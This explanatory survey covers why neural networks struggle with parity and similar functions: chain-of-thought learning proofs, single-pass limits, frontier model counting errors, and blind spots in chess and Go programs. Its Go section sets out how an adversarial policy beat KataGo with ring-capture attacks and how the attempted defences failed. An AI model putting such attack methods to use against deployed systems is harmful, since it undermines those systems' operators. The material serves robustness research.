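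Both halves of this task are easy separately, but the final answer provides little information about one image unless the system already has good scores for the others. Suppose the scores start with a correlation of 0.1 with the true slopes. Each additional image then weakens the training signal for the first one by roughly a factor of ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the signal shrinks exponentially with k in an idealised version of the task. In the real networks, they found that it was already tiny compared with the sampling noise at k = 3. A label for each slope avoids the problem because it does not depend on the other images.

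### Proofs for models that write steps

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof for neural networks that intermediate labels make learning efficient, which the 2017 study had not proved. The proof is for a simple recurrent network that reads d bits, half of which are relevant. The intermediate labels form a tree instead of a running total. The network first writes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then keeps combining the results in pairs until it reaches the answer.

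Each step is simple enough for gradient descent to learn. If s is the sum of two bits, their parity is s(2 − s), which is 1 when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0 or 2. Wies and colleagues proved that the network can learn all these steps with a number of examples and training iterations that grows only polynomially with d.

During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at every step, a method called teacher forcing. After training, it must use its own results, so errors can build up. However, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. Combining 32 bits takes 31 steps, so if each step is wrong once in 1,000 times, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

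Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. On 32-bit strings with 16 relevant bits, a transformer trained with intermediate labels learned the task easily, while one trained without them had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

The proof extends beyond parity to any function computable in polynomial time, which the recurrent network can learn as long as the examples show the result of every small step. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate labels would be enough.

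Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out the same kind of tree. With teacher forcing, it learns any hidden parity in a single gradient update. Attention starts evenly spread over all earlier positions. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the product of each intermediate result and the two values it combines is always +1. With any other pair of values, the product averages about zero over the examples. The update therefore shifts attention toward the right pair at every step. This takes slightly more than d² examples for d bits, or around 4,000 for 64 bits if we ignore constants. The proof fixes in advance the part of the network that computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to attend to.

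Without teacher forcing, the model builds on its own intermediate results during training, so early mistakes spoil everything that follows. To prevent this, Kim and Suzuki switch off the later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The model checks for this on extra strings without answers. For 32 relevant bits, training then takes five updates, one for each level of the tree.

The experiments compared four training methods on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits. Training on the final answer alone failed completely. A model that built on its own unchecked steps got better at the intermediate results but never learned to predict the answer. Models trained with teacher forcing or with checked steps solved the task.

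Kim and Suzuki also proved that training fails without intermediate labels, but their theorem is of little use for realistic amounts of data. For 64-bit strings, it rules out success within 64 updates only with about 64^15 examples, again ignoring constants. As with the earlier hardness results, the experiments are better evidence about ordinary training.

### When nobody supplies the steps

The steps could come from ordinary training data, which may already contain a few worked solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of whole 50-bit strings. In a fraction p of their examples, all the running parities came before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. The researchers first trained a transformer to predict the next token, as developers do with language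 models.

The transformer soon learned to write correct worked solutions, but it made no progress on answering without the steps. It also wrote out the steps as often as its training data did. With p = 0.25, it wrote them out a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, so it was right 62.5% of the time. When it always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy stayed at about 50% even after roughly ten million examples.

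This happens because a worked solution always starts with the first bit of the string, while a bare answer equals that bit half of the time. After the model writes the first bit, the probability that it has begun a worked solution is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.4 when p is 0.25. Stopping is therefore more likely than continuing, so the model stops and gives the first bit as its answer. Continuing becomes more likely when p is above one third, and in experiments accuracy jumped to 100% at about that value.

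Reinforcement learning can push the model past this threshold without anyone supplying new worked solutions. In the simplest version, the model answers many questions and then trains on its own correct responses. Worked solutions are always correct and guesses are correct half of the time, so each round doubles the odds of a worked solution. If worked solutions start at 25% of responses, one round raises their share to 40%. If they start at one in a million, passing the threshold takes 19 rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the examples used in the first stage, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

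For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole procedure is efficient unless worked solutions are exponentially rare. But the model must learn to write these solutions before reinforcement learning starts. When reinforcement learning started too early, responses sometimes got longer without becoming correct. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, a tenth of the examples showed the steps, but the model never learned from them and reinforcement learning did not help. In these experiments, reinforcement learning increased how often the model used a method it already had, and did not produce a new one.

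Real collections of worked solutions also mix different styles. One solution to a parity problem might go from left to right and another from right to left. In April 2026, Joshi, Magen and colleagues proved in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that correct solutions in mixed styles can be impossible to learn from efficiently, even if each style is easy to learn separately. Their proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as the lattice problems behind modern encryption.

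Two sources are enough to cause the difficulty, even if every example is labeled with its source. The learner can train one model on each source, but each model is reliable only on the kinds of questions that its source answered. If the rule that assigns questions to sources is hard to learn, the learner may be unable to pick the right model for a new question. It could still output both answers, at least one of which would usually be right. Joshi and colleagues also give an efficient method for choosing which questions to send to each source as learning proceeds. Their hardness proofs concern functions specially constructed from weighted sums and thresholds, so they do not show that mixed styles make parity hard to learn.

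### Taking the steps away again

A model that learns parity with written steps may later be able to compute it without them. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer and any hidden parity. The model first trains on examples that show all the running parities. Training then removes these parities one at a time from the left, until the model has to give the answer in one forward pass.

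Suppose the relevant bits are the first, third and fourth of five. In the first phase, the model learns to produce the first running parity, which is the first bit, so it puts a weight of 1 on that bit. Training then replaces this target with the parity of the first and third bits. The model's current output is wrong exactly when the third bit is 1, so the error identifies the missing bit. The next phase adds the fourth bit in the same way. The final model adds up the three relevant bits and applies a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. For the input 11000, the sum is 1, so the output is 1.

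For this model, the obstacle was therefore direct training. With the right weights, the model could compute the answer in one pass, and the intermediate labels let gradient descent find those weights. But the theorem assumes that the zigzag function is already in place, so training only has to find the relevant bits.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 25-bit strings with 12 relevant bits, where 10% of the answers were wrong. Direct training failed, but the network succeeded when it received the running parities as extra inputs that were gradually replaced with zeros during training. Training on a mixture of all the stages also worked, so the order was not essential. The extra inputs made learning possible by revealing which bits were relevant.

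Solving the task in one pass can be less reliable than writing out the steps. In other experiments, transformers had to keep a running sum modulo a small number over 15 to 25 steps. Those that wrote out the steps also did well on test strings whose sums followed a different distribution from the training data. As training removed the steps, accuracy on these strings fell, even in runs where accuracy on ordinary strings stayed almost perfect. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the network has to learn the remainder of a sum of many terms at once, and learns it well only for sums that are common in training. Their theorem avoids this problem because the zigzag function is correct for every sum.

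Adding layers did not help much. With the same number of weights, wide networks internalized the steps more often than deep ones, and a single layer was sometimes enough. This suggests that the network learns a parallel method, such as counting, rather than carrying out the written steps one after another in successive layers.

### The ceiling on one pass

*Ceiling of a Task* asks how well any transformer could do without its written steps. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler that does not depend on what the model wrote, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. A model that has internalized its steps also answers in one pass, so the same limit applies.

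For parity, the highest accuracy possible in one pass depends on numerical precision. At fixed precision, one pass cannot count the 1s in a long string, and the ceiling approaches 50% as strings get longer. Parity is then inherently serial, meaning that no fixed number of passes can solve it at every length. If precision grows like the logarithm of the length, one pass can count the 1s, so the ceiling is 100% and parity is not serial. A count up to 1,000 takes ten bits, so at ordinary lengths limited precision does not require a model to write out its steps.

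Writing out the steps matters more in tasks where their order affects the result. In *Ceiling of a Task*, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and has to name their combined effect. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, the ceiling on accuracy without written steps approaches 1 in 60, or 1.7%, even when the transformer can count. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate result were always right for lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When those intermediate results were erased, they were right between 1.5% and 1.9% of the time.

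Other small transformers answered this task without a chain, although their training data included the correct running result at every position. Two-layer models could follow about 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Adding layers lets a single pass follow more rearrangements, but any fixed number of layers fails once the list is long enough. A chain also has to grow with the list. Models that wrote down only some of the running results did no better than guessing.

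In 2024, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes out a polynomial number of steps can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the usual conjectures hold, these include many problems that a transformer can't solve in a single pass. A transformer needs this extra power to compute parity only when its precision is fixed. At higher precision, the steps mainly help by making parity much easier to learn.

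### Code and calculators

A model that can run code does not need to compute parity itself. The Python expression `s.count("1") % 2` gives the parity of a string s of any length. In their study of reinforcement learning, Tsilivis and colleagues note that a calculator reduces multiplication to copying the calculator's output, which transformers do well. Running code likewise reduces parity to copying the code's output.

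The model still has to recognise that the question depends on a parity, decide to run the code, and copy the string correctly. It can also solve a noiseless hidden parity by running Gaussian elimination on the examples, if it identifies parity as a possible rule. Code does not help if the model has to answer immediately or if nothing prompts it to check its answer.

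## Frontier language models on short strings

Without written steps or code, a language model has to compute the parity of a string in one forward pass. GPT-5.2's wrong answer on 11000 came from Sato's systematic search for small problems that the model gets wrong. Sato fixed a type of problem and a prompt, asked for only the answer, and looked for the smallest problem size at which the model made a mistake.

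### The zero-error horizon

The zero-error horizon is the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. In Sato's notation, T_n is the set of all instances of size n or less, and C is the set of instances that the model gets right. The horizon is then

max { n : T_n ⊆ C }

The definition assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token. For parity, the size is the length of the string, so a horizon of 4 means the model is right on all 30 strings of one to four bits and wrong on at least one five-bit string.

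| Problem | Size | GPT-5.2's horizon | Instances up to the horizon | A failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Parity | Length | 4 | 30 | 11000 is odd (correct: even) |
| Balanced brackets | Length | 10 | 2,046 | A string of 11 brackets is balanced (correct: not balanced) |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | 75 | A graph needs three colours (correct: two) |

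A string of 11 brackets can't be balanced, because every opening bracket needs a closing one. The graph colouring task is to find the smallest number of colours needed to give connected points different colours. GPT-5.2 failed on a graph of five points with the connections 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3. Two colours are enough, since points 1 and 3 can be red and the others blue.

Horizons for different problems are hard to compare because the number of instances grows at different rates. A horizon of 4 for parity covers just 30 strings, but a model that guessed would get them all right only about once in a billion attempts. The horizon also doesn't show how many of the 32 five-bit strings GPT-5.2 gets wrong.

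### What accuracy can hide

A model that failed only on 11000 would be right on 61 of the 62 strings of up to five bits, an accuracy of 98%. Accuracy can be even more misleading with brackets. Only 64 of the 2,046 strings of up to ten brackets are balanced, so a model that always answered "not balanced" would score 97%. Its horizon would be 1, because it would fail on "()".

Sato tested multiplication more thoroughly on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows each model's horizon and its accuracy on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The fourth column gives the correlation between whether the model gets a product right and how often that product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100.

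| Parameters | Horizon | Accuracy | Correlation with text frequency | Errors off by a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 0.07 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

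The two largest models made almost the same number of mistakes, 140 and 141, but the 72-billion-parameter model's first mistake involved larger numbers than the other's. If its mistakes were spread at random, about 25 of them would have involved only numbers up to 42, but none did. By contrast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 for 1 × 21.

Sato concludes that small models mostly remember products they have seen, while larger ones calculate. A model that relies on memory fails at unpredictable places, which keeps its horizon low even when its accuracy is high. A model that calculates should fail mainly on products that are hard to calculate. The errors fit this account. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 20 too many and resembles a carrying error. Carries also reduced the odds of a correct answer more in larger models.

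The falling correlation with text frequency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a nearly perfect model makes too few errors for a strong correlation. If every product had a different frequency and all the errors fell on the rarest ones, the correlation would be 0.86 for the smallest model and only 0.21 for the largest. The measured values are about 31% and 18% of these maximums, so the dependence on frequency fell by less than half, not by a factor of seven. Common products also tend to involve small numbers, which are easier to calculate. The errors that are multiples of 10 show that the last digit was right, and Dziri and colleagues found that models can learn the last digit of a product without learning the whole calculation.

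### One mistake, one prompt

A single error sets the horizon. Sato points out that a model can have a horizon of 100 while a slightly different version that misses one problem of size 10 has a horizon of 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in a warning signal, but it makes the horizon a poor summary of general ability.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found that isolated slips are common. They asked 205 models to count identical letters separated by commas, at every length from one upwards. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake. They therefore define counting capacity as the length up to which a model is right more often than not.

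They also report that GPT-5.2's interface rejects the setting that would make its answers most predictable. If so, Sato's horizons for this model may partly depend on chance, because the same question can get different answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects the horizon. Across five multiplication prompts, the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ranged from 26 to 43. When the prompt began by telling the model it was a calculator, the 32-billion model reached 46 and the 72-billion model only 40, which reverses their order in the table. Averaged over the five prompts, the 72-billion model was still ahead, at 42 compared with about 36.

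GPT-5.2 also made mistakes on multiplication and graph colouring, so its failures are not specific to parity. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested the same model on majority vote and on deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, with problem sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. Majority has a much lower average sensitivity than parity, so high sensitivity cannot fully explain why the model fails without reasoning.

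### Tokens and characters

The errors might instead arise because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may not split strings into single digits. It might split 11000 into 110 and 00, and the model would then need to have learned that the first token contains two 1s. Runs of brackets can also merge into longer tokens. If this caused the errors, the problem would be the input format, and the model might still be able to compute parity.

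Separating the characters removes this obstacle. In its chain-of-thought experiments, *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) wrote strings such as abba as lists with each letter in quotation marks. Accuracy at counting letters was often close to chance with ordinary strings, but nearly perfect in many cases with lists. Tokenization can therefore cause serious errors even when a model writes out its steps.

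The evidence from ordinary words is less clear. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that models often count characters better in random strings than in English, and attributes this to tokenization. Random strings had about 1.9 characters per token and English about 3.2. Accuracy was higher for random strings even when both had the same number of tokens, but those random strings would typically have had fewer characters, which also makes counting easier. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), whether models counted a word's letters correctly correlated only weakly with how the word was divided into tokens, and more strongly with the word's length and the true count.

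Counting errors also occur when every item is a separate token. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, which was tokenized as ten tokens for all five. Three of the models gave the wrong number. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, answered 8.

Venkatesh then trained a simple formula to predict the length of the list from the model's internal values. The formula recovered the count almost perfectly, even in the layers where the wrong answer was forming. In all three models, a block of units near the end of the network replaced the count with a wrong number. Switching that block off changed the wrong answer. Putting commas between the words corrected the answers of two of the three models.

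The two larger models counted ten apples correctly, but when the fifth word was "banana", leaving nine apples, one answered 10 and the other 8. The version with "banana" is closer to parity, where the model has to count the 1s and ignore the 0s.

Dai and Fan found the same difference in six larger open models. When they mixed the target letter with other items, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts the models handled easily when all items were identical. This may be why GPT-5.2 can count 113 comma-separated letters without reasoning but fails on the string 11000. The two tests also differ in tokenization, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

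To measure the effect of format, Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbols and separators. Changing the separator could make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by §. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within each model, so familiar formats may help for other reasons.

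Models also miscount things that are not text. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), GPT-5 mini counted dots in images reliably only up to 7, and only up to 2 with its reasoning turned off. Tokenization contributes to some character-level errors, but it is not the only cause of miscounting. The simplest way to check whether it caused the error on 11000 would be to ask GPT-5.2 about the same digits separated by commas. Merged characters are a less likely cause of the graph-colouring error, because the numbers in the list of connections were already separate.

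### With written reasoning

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at majority and path-finding at every reasoning level above "none". Its token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size, as one would expect if it worked through the input piece by piece.

Reasoning also helps with parity, though not always enough. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 49.6% on a parity task when it answered immediately and 76.5% when it reasoned first. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on such tasks scored 98.3%, with responses about one-sixth as long. Much of Qwen3-8B's remaining difficulty therefore probably came from how it wrote out the steps.

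Sato also tried the bracket problem on GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, through OpenAI's web interface in January 2026. The model often called unbalanced strings balanced. The trials were informal, so they show that the errors persisted with reasoning but do not give a reliable error rate.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings of roughly 128 to 4,000 bits. Accuracy fell with length and was especially low for strings that repeated the same short sequence many times. A model that writes out a running parity for such a string could fail because it loses its place and skips or repeats a bit, even if every XOR is correct.

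Counting identical items is an extreme case because nothing in the text distinguishes one item from the next. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning and found a median change of zero in counting capacity, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They found large gains when models had to track which objects had swapped places, a task in which each step is easy to identify. Written reasoning can still fail on long sequences of this kind. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) reports accuracies of 17–42% with written reasoning and 76–94% with tools on a task that involves tracking rearrangements.

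It can also be hard to tell whether a model answered without reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer in the dot-counting study, even when the prompt asked only for a number, and its reasoning cannot be switched off completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning can be switched off, but in one of Dai and Fan's experiments the model still wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies with reasoning off, despite an instruction to give only a number.

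### Models from later in 2026

There appear to be no published scores, with or without written reasoning, on parity, balanced brackets or multiplication for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Sato's figures are for GPT-5.2 and should not be assumed to apply to these models.

The closest evidence on newer models is Dai and Fan's counting test, which includes some of those models' immediate predecessors. The table shows counting capacities for letters separated by commas.

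| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, each in a single configuration. Newer models did not consistently count further than older ones from the same company, so there is no reliable trend to extrapolate to the December models. Some of the differences may also come from how much counting each model writes out when its reasoning is nominally off.

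Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes differed from GPT-5.2's error on 11000. On sequences beyond its capacity, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right on 233 of 240 sequences of up to 479 letters. The last digit is the count modulo 10, and it determines whether the count is odd or even. This model, which reasons before it answers, could therefore usually find the remainder at lengths where it could no longer give the total.

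## Do these functions predict where strong systems fail?

The trouble with parity suggests a way to forecast blind spots in strong systems. As an argument, the forecast has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The task requires a function with no partial signal, so that seeing most of the input, or having a nearly right rule, is no better than guessing.
2. Training rewarded only the final outcome.
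3. The training data did not cover the cases in question.
4. No search, written step or tool makes up for this when the system is in use.
5. Therefore the system does no better than chance on those cases.

A shorter version goes straight from the first premise to the conclusion.

Even together, the premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because it also depends on the network's architecture. Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on parity. The premises held equally for both, but only the transformers failed on longer strings.

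An analyst has to judge the fourth premise before testing the system. The Nim programs, for example, had a search that did not always find the right move. If the analyst calls a search inadequate only after the system has failed, no test can show the argument to be wrong.

Outsiders usually cannot check the second and third premises for commercial language models, because developers publish little about their training data. GPT-5.2's wrong answer on 11000 fits the conclusion, but it is one error by a model whose training is mostly unknown. Game programs are easier to study because their training methods are public.

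### Two chess positions

Zhou and Riis looked for parity problems in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They used a large network from around 2021 and built a chess position that imitates Nim. On the left side of the board, pawn moves stand for taking one or two counters from heaps of three and two. On the right, whoever moves first loses, so each player wants to make the last move on the left.

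The winning move advances a pawn by one square, which takes one counter from the heap of three and leaves two equal heaps. The policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and gave 50.4% to a two-square advance that loses. The value network evaluated both moves correctly, estimating a 90.3% chance of winning after the right one and 18.4% after the wrong one. The search switched to the right move after examining three positions.

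Parity probably did not cause the policy's mistake. The losing move takes both counters from the heap of two, which would win in the heap game. The opponent would face a single heap of three and have to leave one or two counters, which the player could then take. The move presumably loses in chess because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting square, so the pawns do not follow the heap rules exactly. A network also has little need to learn a general rule for two such small heaps.

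Another position comes from a game that Leela played against the chess engine Stockfish. White can force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move. The policy network ranked this move second, at 16.5%, behind a rook check at 35.9%. The value network rated the two moves almost equally, at 63.5% and 64.5%. The search had still not found the mate after more than a million positions, though a conventional engine would find it almost instantly.

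This is a real blind spot, but the argument gives no reason to expect it, and Zhou and Riis identify no parity in it. The complete program solved the position built to imitate Nim but failed on this one.

### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

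KataGo, the strongest open Go program, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

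The adversary makes a small group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo often plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the ring's liberties. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the ring.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It won 82% of 50 games at a million positions and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot without computer help.

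The same weakness exists in other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, and human players have since used the same strategy against several others.

### Counting liberties

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count a group's liberties, the network can pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round, and the same liberties can be counted again. A ring with ten liberties might appear to have thirty after three laps, which would make the group seem perfectly safe.

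Wu reports that in many of these positions, editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but it does not establish that double counting is the mechanism. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general account.

A liberty count is very different from a parity because each liberty adds only one to the total, so a network that overlooks a liberty is only slightly wrong. The harder part is recognising that the ring is closed, which is an AND function because every link must be present. If a possible ring had 20 links and each were present half of the time, it would be closed about once in a million cases, so "not closed" would almost always be the right answer. The average sensitivity of this AND is about 0.00004, compared with 20 for a 20-bit parity.

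Training therefore fails on hidden parities and on rings in Go for nearly opposite reasons. On a hidden parity, the network makes errors constantly, but the errors do not indicate which bits matter. Large rings in danger are rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games by Wu's estimate, so the network has few errors to learn from. When KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from ring positions, its predictions changed greatly within two months. The third premise of the argument explains KataGo's failure well, but the first does not hold.

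Other systems also have trouble with liberties when no ring is involved. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-based Go model could tell if a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, which players call atari. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, the same move gave atari in one position but not the other. The model got both right in 14.6% of pairs, compared with 25% for independent coin flips, and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. Accuracy was lower for larger groups. The model seems to react to how weak a group looks without reliably counting its liberties.

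### Attempts to repair KataGo

If missing examples cause these failures, adding them should help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
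| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

After each round of training against an adversary, KataGo could beat that adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, but it had not learned a general rule about rings. The new attacks used rings of other sizes and shapes, or with different stones inside them, and people find all of these equally easy to handle.

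The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, because attention can connect distant points in one layer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

A later experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary for the weakness either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the attack had a 70.44% chance of working against the convolutional network and 23.91% against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Dangerous rings are rare in human games too, so missing examples can explain the convolutional network's weakness. The mixed network's better result shows that architecture also matters.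 However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and each of KataGo's defences looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

Their ladder test more closely resembles parity and compositional functions. A ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board, and a single stone far along its path can reverse the outcome. Following it takes a long chain of simple steps. The convolutional network recognised ladders with 59.15% accuracy and the mixed network with 80.01%. KataGo avoids much of this difficulty because its code calculates which stones a ladder can capture and gives the network the result as an input.

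One of the new attacks on KataGo made it give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier boards prevented it from recapturing. The attack did not involve rings, and no part of it resembles parity. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### Rare inputs and rare answers

These failures suggest a competing prediction, that systems fail on whatever was rare in training. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this cleanly. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. The model learned to write out the moves and solved 99.9% of new random puzzles.

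The model failed on a puzzle that was one move from the solution. Given a finished puzzle, it made several moves and then tried an impossible one. It was more than 97% confident in its first wrong moves. Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. The model writes its solution step by step, and the puzzles it failed on need almost no calculation. The failure therefore fits the rarity of such puzzles in training rather than the parity argument, which predicts success.

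An ordinary-looking input can have a rare answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Both cases require the same small modular sum for each letter, so the difference cannot come from the function. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, was much more accurate but still did better when the answer was likely.

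Rarity is also an incomplete predictor of failure. In the hidden-parity experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, no kind of string was rarer than any other, so rarity would predict success, but training failed on the longer strings. Sato's results on multiplication also suggest that text frequency matters less in larger models.

### Forecasts from formal languages

Theorists have tried to predict more precisely which rules a transformer will extend to longer inputs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) describes tasks in a small programming language based on counting. It predicts that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if a single program in this language solves the task at every length. The proof assumes an idealised training procedure that prefers simple solutions, so it does not show that gradient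 descent will find them.

The experiments largely agreed with the theory's predictions. Transformers learned majority and extended it to longer strings, but did not do so for parity. Copying was a more revealing test. A transformer can copy a string of distinct symbols by finding the symbol it has just written and outputting the next one. If symbols repeat, it finds several matches and can continue from the wrong one. The theory predicts success with distinct symbols and failure with repeated ones, and the experiments confirmed both.

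Copying is not a parity-like task, since part of the input determines part of the output, so the parity argument would not predict failures at copying. The leading models in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* later had particular trouble with repetitive strings, which fits the formal prediction. However, those models differ in many ways from the small ones that Huang and colleagues trained.

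### A forecast about physics data

*Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the argument more successfully, to predict which kinds of scientific data a neural network cannot learn to reproduce. The network sees unlabeled samples from a distribution and has to generate new ones like them.

Suppose the data consist of random strings that always contain an even number of 1s. Any subset that leaves out at least one bit looks completely random, as it would if every string had an odd number of 1s. Kumar and colleagues call such distributions locally indistinguishable. They argue that a network will learn a mixture of them and miss the global rule.

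Standard measures of training would barely reveal a failure to learn the parity rule. A network that generates completely random 49-bit strings breaks the rule half the time. But its loss is 49 bits per string, only one bit more than a perfect model's, because it spreads its probability over twice as many strings as it should.

The main test uses the toric code, a method for protecting quantum information. Quantum bits sit on the edges of a square grid, and a check at each point where edges meet detects errors on those edges. Flipping one quantum bit changes the results of the checks at both ends of its edge, so the number of failed checks is always even. Kumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to generate the results of 49 checks at different error rates.

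The number of checks that report an error is always even. At low error rates, these checks come in close pairs, so one that seems to have no partner nearby is a sign of an odd total, and the network can learn the rule from small neighbourhoods. At high error rates, the pairs spread out and overlap until a small neighbourhood gives no useful information about whether the total is even. The theory predicts this change at an error rate of about 10.9%, where the code also stops protecting its information. Above that rate, the network failed to learn that the total is even.

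Kumar and colleagues use conditional mutual information to forecast such failures. It measures how much one region of the data reveals about a distant region when everything between them is known. For data arranged along a line, they proved that a learner can work efficiently from small regions if this quantity falls quickly with distance. No efficient learner that works from small regions can tell apart two distributions that are locally indistinguishable.

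In a simplified analysis, the gradient for n checks along a line at the highest noise level shrinks like (1 − 2r)^n, where r measures how far the model is from the right answer. With 49 checks and r = 0.1, this factor is about 0.00002, leaving little training signal.

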